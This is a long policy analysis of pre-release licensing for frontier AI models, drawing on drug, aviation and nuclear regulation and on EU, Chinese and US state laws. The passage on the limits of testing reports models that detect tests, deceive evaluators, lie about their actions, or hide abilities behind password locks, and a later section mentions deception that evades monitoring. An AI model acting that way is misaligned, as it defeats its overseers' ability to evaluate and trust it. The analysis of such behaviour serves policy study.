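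Private assessors may not be faster than government testers either. They help when the government has too many assessments to do itself, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers, and testing their models directly could be quicker than creating and certifying a new industry of assessors. The number of assessments could still grow as companies update their models and use more of them internally. At the current scale, the case for government testers is stronger, provided that Congress pays for enough of them and outsiders can check their methods. Putting a private assessor between the developer and the agency adds time, which makes a very short deadline harder to justify.

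### Rules or principles

The examiners also need a standard, which could be a rule or a principle. Under a rule, the flaw-finding model might fail if it breaks into more than three of 20 practice networks. Under a principle, it might fail if it gives outsiders substantial help with serious cyberattacks. With the rule, the developer knows what counts as failing, and a court has something definite to check. But the developer could train the model to do badly on those 20 networks, and the limit of three may make little sense a year later. The principle covers attacks that nobody listed in advance, but two honest officials could apply it differently.

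In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and moving toward rules as officials learn more, though they think some requirements could be rules from the start. Their advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. If those assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rule-based approach might be better.

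Vague principles put a lot of trust in the agency, but the same proposal assumes that regulators have limited expertise. A license could use rules for what can already be specified, such as who may access the weights, which tests the developer must run and when it must file the results. The agency would apply a principle to make the final judgment about danger, and give written reasons that a court could review. Khan adds that an agency cannot simply rewrite binding requirements whenever the technology changes. American administrative law generally requires it to invite public comment and explain the change, which slows updates but makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private.

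### How much the tests can prove

Some of the risks have no accepted test. Khan wrote in June 2026 that there were no agreed methods for evaluating cyber abilities, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. A law could require these evaluations before anyone knows what a passing result should look like.

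Tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The flaw-finding model might refuse to attack a practice network that looks artificial and then help with a real attack. *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which ordinary chatbots deceived evaluators and lied about what they had done. It also cites research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password. Because researchers built those locks deliberately, the work shows that a model can hide abilities from examiners, but not how often commercial models do. Anthropic would require developers to report deception outside tests as a critical safety incident if a model used it to get around their controls and thereby materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

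Testers can underestimate a model even when it hides nothing. Researchers found that asking models to write out their reasoning step by step improved the results of all sufficiently capable models without further training. Examiners who tested those models before this discovery would have reported scores that were too low.

In 2024 *Certified Safe* reported that virtually all benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for frontier AI become too easy to be useful within a few years. On one widely used set of multiple-choice questions, scores rose from 32% for a model trained before 2020 to 90% for Google's Gemini Ultra, about the level of human experts. If a benchmark stays useful for only months, officials might choose it while a model is training and find that every new model passes it by the time they have to decide on the license.

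The FAA can require that a commercial space launch cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties from certain hazards. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for most AI risks, but invented numbers can show how test errors would affect a licensing system. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If the agency holds every flagged model, it will on average hold 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and release 1 dangerous model. About 30% of the models it holds will be dangerous.

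The results change with the error rates:

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged | Dangerous models released | Safe models held | Dangerous share of held models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 80% | 2% | 1 | 1.9 | 68% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.25 | 9.5 | 33% |
| 95% | 30% | 0.25 | 28.5 | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 21% |

Reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% makes a hold much more likely to be justified, but the same number of dangerous models get through. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% barely changes the dangerous share of held models, but it cuts dangerous releases by three quarters. An agency could reach that higher catch rate by being stricter, but this would cause more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose to 30%, the agency would hold 28.5 safe models and stop less than one additional dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends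 on how much harm the additional dangerous model would do and how long the safe ones would have to wait.

The share of holds that are mistakes also depends on the proportion of applications that involve dangerous models. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the original test would hold an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones for every 100 tested, so about 93% of its holds would be mistakes. A trigger that brings in many ordinary models would therefore produce more mistaken holds even if the test stayed the same.

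The agency can retest a held model instead of refusing it outright. Suppose it retests the 13.5 held models from the original example, using a test with the same error rates but whose mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would still hold 3.2 dangerous models but only 0.95 safe ones. However, it would also clear another 0.8 dangerous models, bringing the total number of dangerous models released to 1.8.

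Evaluator shopping would do more damage. A developer could take a dangerous model to three evaluators and submit only the most favorable report. If each evaluator had an independent 80% chance of catching the danger, the chance of at least one clean report would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Requiring the developer to file every report would remove that advantage. It would not help if all three evaluators missed the danger for the same reason, for example because the model recognized their tests.

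## What approval prevents and what it costs

Even an unreliable test can be worth requiring if the harm it might prevent is far larger than the losses from waiting for it. Supporters of licensing think the most capable AI models meet this condition, because lawsuits and penalties would come too late to prevent the worst harms. Opponents think the delay would cause greater losses than supporters admit, and that officials would abuse the power to refuse approval. Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors have needed approval for decades, so there is some evidence on both claims.

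### Harms that lawsuits cannot repair

When a chemical plant explodes, its owner's insurance, bonds and capital can pay the victims. A fall 2026 op-ed in Common Dreams points out that these tools work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It connects the problem to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants that privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the damage a company does to others. No payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the op-ed concludes that only regulation before any harm occurs would work.

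The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less once the damage exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could spend $1 billion on safeguards that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguards would reduce the expected harm by 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so they would be worth the cost to society. But the company could lose at most $50 billion in court, so the safeguards would reduce its expected payout by only 0.005 × $50 billion, or $250 million. On average, it would save $750 million by leaving them out. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but insurers can go bankrupt too.

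This argument covers only harms that would cost more than the developer could pay. Lawsuits can still deter a company whose coding tool deletes a customer's files, so the argument supports licensing for a short list of catastrophic risks better than licensing for every harm.

Some harms also continue after a company agrees to stop, because it cannot recall published weights. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), co-written by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, adds the problem of theft. There is little risk that anyone will seize a drug that failed its trials and use it for something else, but a thief could use an unreleased AI model immediately.

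Approval can also make companies learn more about their own products. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the company runs more tests. A drug company also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since its profits depend on future approvals. That incentive could be strong for AI developers because they release new models often.

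In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a comment for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) replies that developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to be careful. In April 2026 Anthropic found through its own testing that its Mythos model could exploit software flaws throughout the digital economy. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could improve their defenses. Lyons expects lawsuits to strengthen such incentives and to show, case by case, which design choices injure people.

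The Mythos case shows that a company can restrain itself without a license, but not that its competitors would, or that Anthropic would do so again under more financial pressure. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, which would make a long pause very expensive.

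### Delay and foreign competition

Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, is one of the main statements of the opposing case. He notes that developers often build models in months, whereas the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, and he expects the delay and uncertainty to discourage experiments. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* goes further, arguing that holding back a frontier model could do more damage than delaying a treatment for one disease because it could slow progress across the whole economy. For example, AI can help doctors read scans, match patients to clinical trials and find flaws in software.

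How much this matters depends on how long the review takes. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a 45-day wait uses up a quarter of that time, while a five-year wait would make the model worthless. The aircraft figure overstates the wait, since much of the review overlaps with design and flight testing. An AI authority could also do part of its work while the model trains.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* offers another reply. It expects most of the economic gains from AI to come from using the technology, with competition passing much of the value to customers, so growth depends more on wide adoption than on low barriers for developers. This is a good answer to complaints about developers' compliance costs, but a weaker one to complaints about delay, because customers can't adopt a model that isn't available. They can keep using the previous model, though, so they lose only the improvement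 while they wait, which is much less than a patient loses when a delayed drug is the only treatment.

Castro also argues that American rules would not stop progress elsewhere. Foreign developers would face fewer constraints, and anyone could download their open-weight models. He compares this to encryption, where restricting mainstream American providers would do little to stop determined criminals. He would rather improve the weak security of existing systems and give CAISI more money to test models. Both are good ideas with or without licensing, and even a half-year lead over foreign open-weight models would leave time to fix some of the security weaknesses.

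Carpenter and Ezell agree that an approval system would need international coordination, because AI risks can spread across borders. They don't assume that countries would compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it tightened over time, and many observers now consider it stricter.

### Entry barriers and capture

A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies most. If an application cost $20 million, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. Lyons says established developers can absorb such costs, while start-ups may never enter the market. Licensing requirements may also push companies toward similar products, leaving them fewer ways to compete.

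Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Lyons believes Altman's concern about safety was genuine when he asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. But Lyons quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who observed that utility companies had often sought regulation because they found competition inconvenient. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic's proposals help the company impress investors and strengthen its market position. These motives are a good reason to check the details of a company's proposal, though a rule can benefit both its sponsor and the public.

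The best reply is to exempt small developers. *Certified Safe* argues that few models would need approval because dangerous capabilities require large investments, and it put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024. A $20 million application would add a fifth to that cost, a substantial amount but probably not enough to decide whether the company exists. The reply fails if the approval threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, or if it covers university labs that modify someone else's model.

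Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with a few large firms, because a regulator can identify and monitor them. The market concentration that critics fear could therefore make licensing easier to run. A regulator that wants new companies to enter would need to pay for more inspectors as they arrive.

### Political favoritism

Castro says that once a release needs government permission, technical decisions inevitably become political. He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all of the company's frontier models. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, adds that an administration could extract concessions from a developer that needs its approval to earn revenue, and that these might serve the public at first but later restrict speech.

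Officials can exert this pressure without a licensing law, as they did in June 2026 when they used export controls against an Anthropic model. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes FDA-style approval but thinks this informal approach could be worse. If Congress created the process, officials would have to tie decisions to specific risks, publish their reasons and allow appeals.

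In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would let the government block a model over only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. He also wants protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Such limits would help a developer challenge a refusal, but would help less if the agency delayed its decision.

### What the regulator knows

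Lyons distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probability of harm, from uncertainty, where they can't. A drug's chemistry is fixed and its dangers are measurable, but a language model's behavior comes from billions of parameters interacting with a nearly endless range of requests. Even the model's developers can't eliminate hallucinations, false statements it presents as fact, so Lyons doubts a government program could certify the model as safe. At best, he says, certification would reduce some risks and create a false sense of security.

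Carpenter and Ezell share part of this concern. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have good statistics on it, but nobody has comparable indicators of catastrophic AI risk. Testers also tend to check for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He thinks rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the most important risks, but he now considers the risks clear enough to test for.

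Uncertainty is also a problem for Lyons's alternative. A developer that can't predict what its model will do can't reliably prevent it from causing harm, and a court learns about the danger only after someone gets hurt. A license could also require evidence about a few specific dangers rather than certify that a model is safe in general, and both sides already want CAISI to test for some of those dangers. They disagree about whether a bad result should stop the release, and the answer depends partly on how often the tests are wrong.

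### Drugs: faster reviews and missed dangers

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency committed to deadlines in return. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and the FDA kept its power to reject drugs. The fees and deadlines were introduced together, so these figures can't separate their effects.

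Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the change saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients faster access to new drugs. They put the possible harm at no more than about 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even the least favorable combination of these figures leaves a net gain of 84,000 years, so slower approval would have lost more years of life than it saved. The study compares slow reviews with faster ones, so it doesn't show what would happen without any review.

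Approval can also reduce the number of products that companies develop. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared drug introductions before and after Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. The number of new drugs per year fell by more than half. The decline had started before 1962, and introductions also fell in other countries, so the law probably explains only part of it. It is hard to count the patients who would have benefited from drugs that companies never developed.

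Carpenter studied the opposite danger, that deadlines make reviewers approve unsafe drugs. He and his colleagues compared drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest on an American drug label. After a dispute with the FDA over data errors, Carpenter published new figures, which appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. At the 5% rate, about 4 of the 88 would have had severe problems instead of about 13.

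The comparison doesn't prove that deadlines caused the difference. A drug with puzzling trial results might keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also be more likely to cause trouble later. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, criticized a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter's team for omitting obvious factors of this kind and for clear errors in its data. The effect is plausible but disputed, and it is still a reason to be careful with an AI law that forces an overworked team to decide by a fixed date.

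Approved drugs can still turn out to be dangerous. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, and cites an earlier American figure of 2.9% (16 of 548). Carpenter and Ezell cite a study which found that, five years after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. An AI license that relies on promises of testing after release could have the same problem, because the agency loses leverage once the product is on sale.

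### Aircraft: when the manufacturer checks itself

*Certified Safe* describes aircraft approval as remarkably successful. It counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, but the count leaves out those deaths because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

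The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new plane, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but the company whose work they approve also pays them. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could push the plane's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

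After investigating for about 18 months, the House Transportation Committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had rushed to compete with Airbus, made bad assumptions about how pilots would respond, and withheld important information from the FAA and pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The committee also found that some of the authorized employees had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts to suit Boeing.

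A separate panel of international aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing hadn't evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted. An AI authority could make a similar mistake if it approved many small changes to a model separately. The MAX inquiries also show that the legal power to refuse approval isn't enough, because the FAA had that power but lacked the information and independence to use it well.

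### Reactors: approval without construction

After 1978, American regulators didn't authorize construction of another power reactor until 2012, when they approved two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at roughly double the original cost estimate.

Licensing can discourage construction without a formal ban. For decades, a company needed one permit to build a nuclear reactor and another license to operate it, so it might spend billions of dollars before knowing whether it could sell electricity. Each delay added interest on its loans. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, after state and local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an accident at a plant they approved,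 but few people will blame them for pollution from the coal plant that ran instead.

Construction also stopped because demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected and high interest rates made large projects expensive. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of that increase.

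The Common Dreams op-ed says licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. In nuclear power, that claim fits operating reactors better than the reactor projects that companies abandoned. An AI company needs to keep releasing new models, so it is more like a company trying to build reactors than one operating them.

### Where the comparisons break

A drug has a fixed composition, and its trial measures a defined result, such as whether tumors shrink. Researchers can combine results from thousands of patients because all of them took the same substance. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and plan a cyberattack, so no single result can show whether it is safe. Its developer may also change it every month, and customers can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell warn that these changes make it hard to tell when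 a model has become a new product, or whether evidence about one version applies to another.

Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that the FDA had approved more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, but that its system didn't cover the full range of AI in clinics, especially generative tools. If a specialized regulator struggles to cover medical AI, a regulator of general-purpose models will probably struggle more.

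According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the FAA approves aircraft in two stages, first certifying the design and then certifying the manufacturer to make copies of it. AI models are easy to copy perfectly, so the second stage would add little for them. Approval is difficult because a model's design keeps changing. Large training runs are at least hard to hide, as reactors are. Carpenter and Ezell note that the companies supplying the computing power could notice a run even if the developer said nothing.

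Bank supervision may be a better model for overseeing something that changes constantly. American regulators review hundreds or thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI authority would oversee far fewer companies, but it would still need people to follow each developer's work between releases.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of AI may not exist yet, though better tests and oversight could create them. They point out that American drug regulation developed over decades. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect products and remove them from the market, but Congress didn't require review before sale until 1938. Governments could similarly start with registration and incident reports for AI, then add a veto over deployment as they learn what to test.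 But this approach depends on recovering from early mistakes, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this might be difficult for the worst AI harms.

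## What laws in force already require

Carpenter and Ezell's gradual path starts with registration and incident reports and adds a veto later. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have taken early steps along it by passing laws about catastrophic risks from frontier models, but none of these laws makes a developer wait for official approval before release. China does make companies wait before launching a public AI service, though its tests mostly concern the content of the service's answers.

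### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale harm that can spread across the EU. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

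The Act covers these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code or by other means, and Meta declined to sign.

A developer that signs writes a general safety framework and applies it to each model. It must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. It has promised to go ahead only if that risk is acceptable.

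The developer then explains its decision in a model report. For the flaw-finding model, the report would describe the hacking tests and their results, the filters that keep customers from misusing the ability, any work by outside evaluators, and the circumstances in which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold. The developer should send the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and complete it up to 15 business days later.

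Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through the developer's online interface or by examining the source code. It can order a developer to comply or to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is still not a license, because the Act requires no approval or waiting period before release. A release remains lawful even if nobody at the AI Office reads the model report. To stop a model, the Commission has to gather evidence and justify a restriction, which the developer can challenge in the EU's courts. A license would instead require the developer to justify the release beforehand.

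The Commission's powers can still influence a release. Officials learn about a large model early, and a developer that knows they doubt its safeguards may delay the launch rather than risk a recall. That pressure is much weaker once the developer has published the model's weights.

### China

China's system comes closer to licensing. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. This category includes ordinary chatbots. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so training and internal use need no filing.

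The company first tests its service or hires a firm to test it. It then sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China a security assessment, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and try out the service, then forward the application to the national office. A successful applicant receives a filing number, which it must display to users. A service built on a model that has already been through this process can usually use a simpler local registration.

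The filing is in substance a license to offer the service, not just a notification, because a company that launches before the regulator accepts its application risks an order to suspend the service.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should cover. It is formally a recommended standard, but applicants use it to prepare their files. Its main tests have fixed sizes and pass marks:

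| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
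| Questions the service should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A company can't pass both of the last two tests by making its chatbot block every sensitive topic, because a chatbot that refused everything would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

The question bank covers 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values," discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialized services. The 90% mark applies to the whole sample. If a company spread 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, about 32 each, the service could give unacceptable answers to every question about three of the risks and still score just over 90%. Officials also run their own tests, so they might catch these failures.

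The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and by November 2025 the total was roughly 600. These figures show that a government can review AI services in large numbers before launch. They are weaker evidence that it could review frontier models for catastrophic risks. Checking whether a chatbot gives an acceptable answer about history is much easier than finding out how much it could help a skilled attacker, and the flaw-finding model could pass every test in the table.

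The AI governance framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 is guidance. It discusses risks such as loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but they set no test that a frontier model must pass before training or release.

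### The shared American template

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, Alston & Bird report. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all three states. However, Mondaq reports that a House draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

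California and New York use the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The final text of the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute total. A developer that keeps improving one base model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, must therefore add up the compute from each stage.

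Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they handle risks from internal use. New York defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

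Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can be brief, covering details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

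The New York report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so a developer can publish it with the model. No official has to read it first, and the act does not let the state block a release because of the report's contents.

New York requires a large developer to follow its own framework and can punish it for failing to do so. If the framework commits the developer not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks without help, releasing one would be a violation. But the developer can change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change along with its justification. The public might therefore learn that a rule was weakened only after a model has been released under the weaker rule.

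The state laws require developers to describe their safety practices and follow them. The EU AI Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can object if they do too little. ARI complains that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately, which is a fair description of the state laws but less fair to the EU.

### California's incident reports and voluntary auditors

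Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations," which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

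GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which is much milder than a licensing requirement. It expressly does not require anyone to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model. The California State Senate announcement calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

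SB 813 partly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own evaluator. An organization can charge market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the organization may still hope for repeat business. The agency will also have procedures for suspending or removing auditors with conflicts that compromise their independence.

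The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria. There may therefore be few or no officially designated auditors throughout 2027.

### New York's registration rule

New York's original RAISE bill, passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the text with one close to California's and removed the ban. The ban would not have required a license, since the developer would have judged the risk first and the state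 could have acted only if it disagreed.

New York's final law contains one condition that resembles a license. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the oversight office's costs. This condition applies before release, and before training if the training takes place in the state. The statement covers the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people, but not what the model can do. The law gives officials no power to refuse a complete statement because they consider the model dangerous.

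The penalty for not filing is also small. The identical Assembly version, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, sets it at $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid costs. A full year would come to $365,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. The act provides only for money penalties, though the words "may not develop, deploy, or operate" might help the state seek a court order under other laws.

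New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report.

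The definition of a reportable incident leaves out some events that officials would probably want to hear about. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the flaw-finding model broke into a real company's network and did modest damage, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in this way.

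Large developers must also send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the current deadline as 30 days after the end of each quarter. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model months before release, but the law gives officials no power to stop the internal use. It also exempts the summaries from public records requests.

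The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it would not face a fine under that clause for failing to do so.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the act. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register by January 1. A new center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first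 full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and suggested then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch." DIGIT can write rules to carry out the act and can add reporting and publication requirements, but a mandatory kill switch would probably need a new law.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows the same template and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law goes a significant step further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The audits are annual and begin in 2028. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

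An audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, so a company can't simply hide a bad audit. But a company may get a good result by complying with a weak framework, and the auditor has no power to delay a release. A developer that releases a model soon after one audit may also have replaced that model by the next.

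In Illinois, developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Large developers must also submit regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and penalties have the same $1 million and $3 million limits as in New York.

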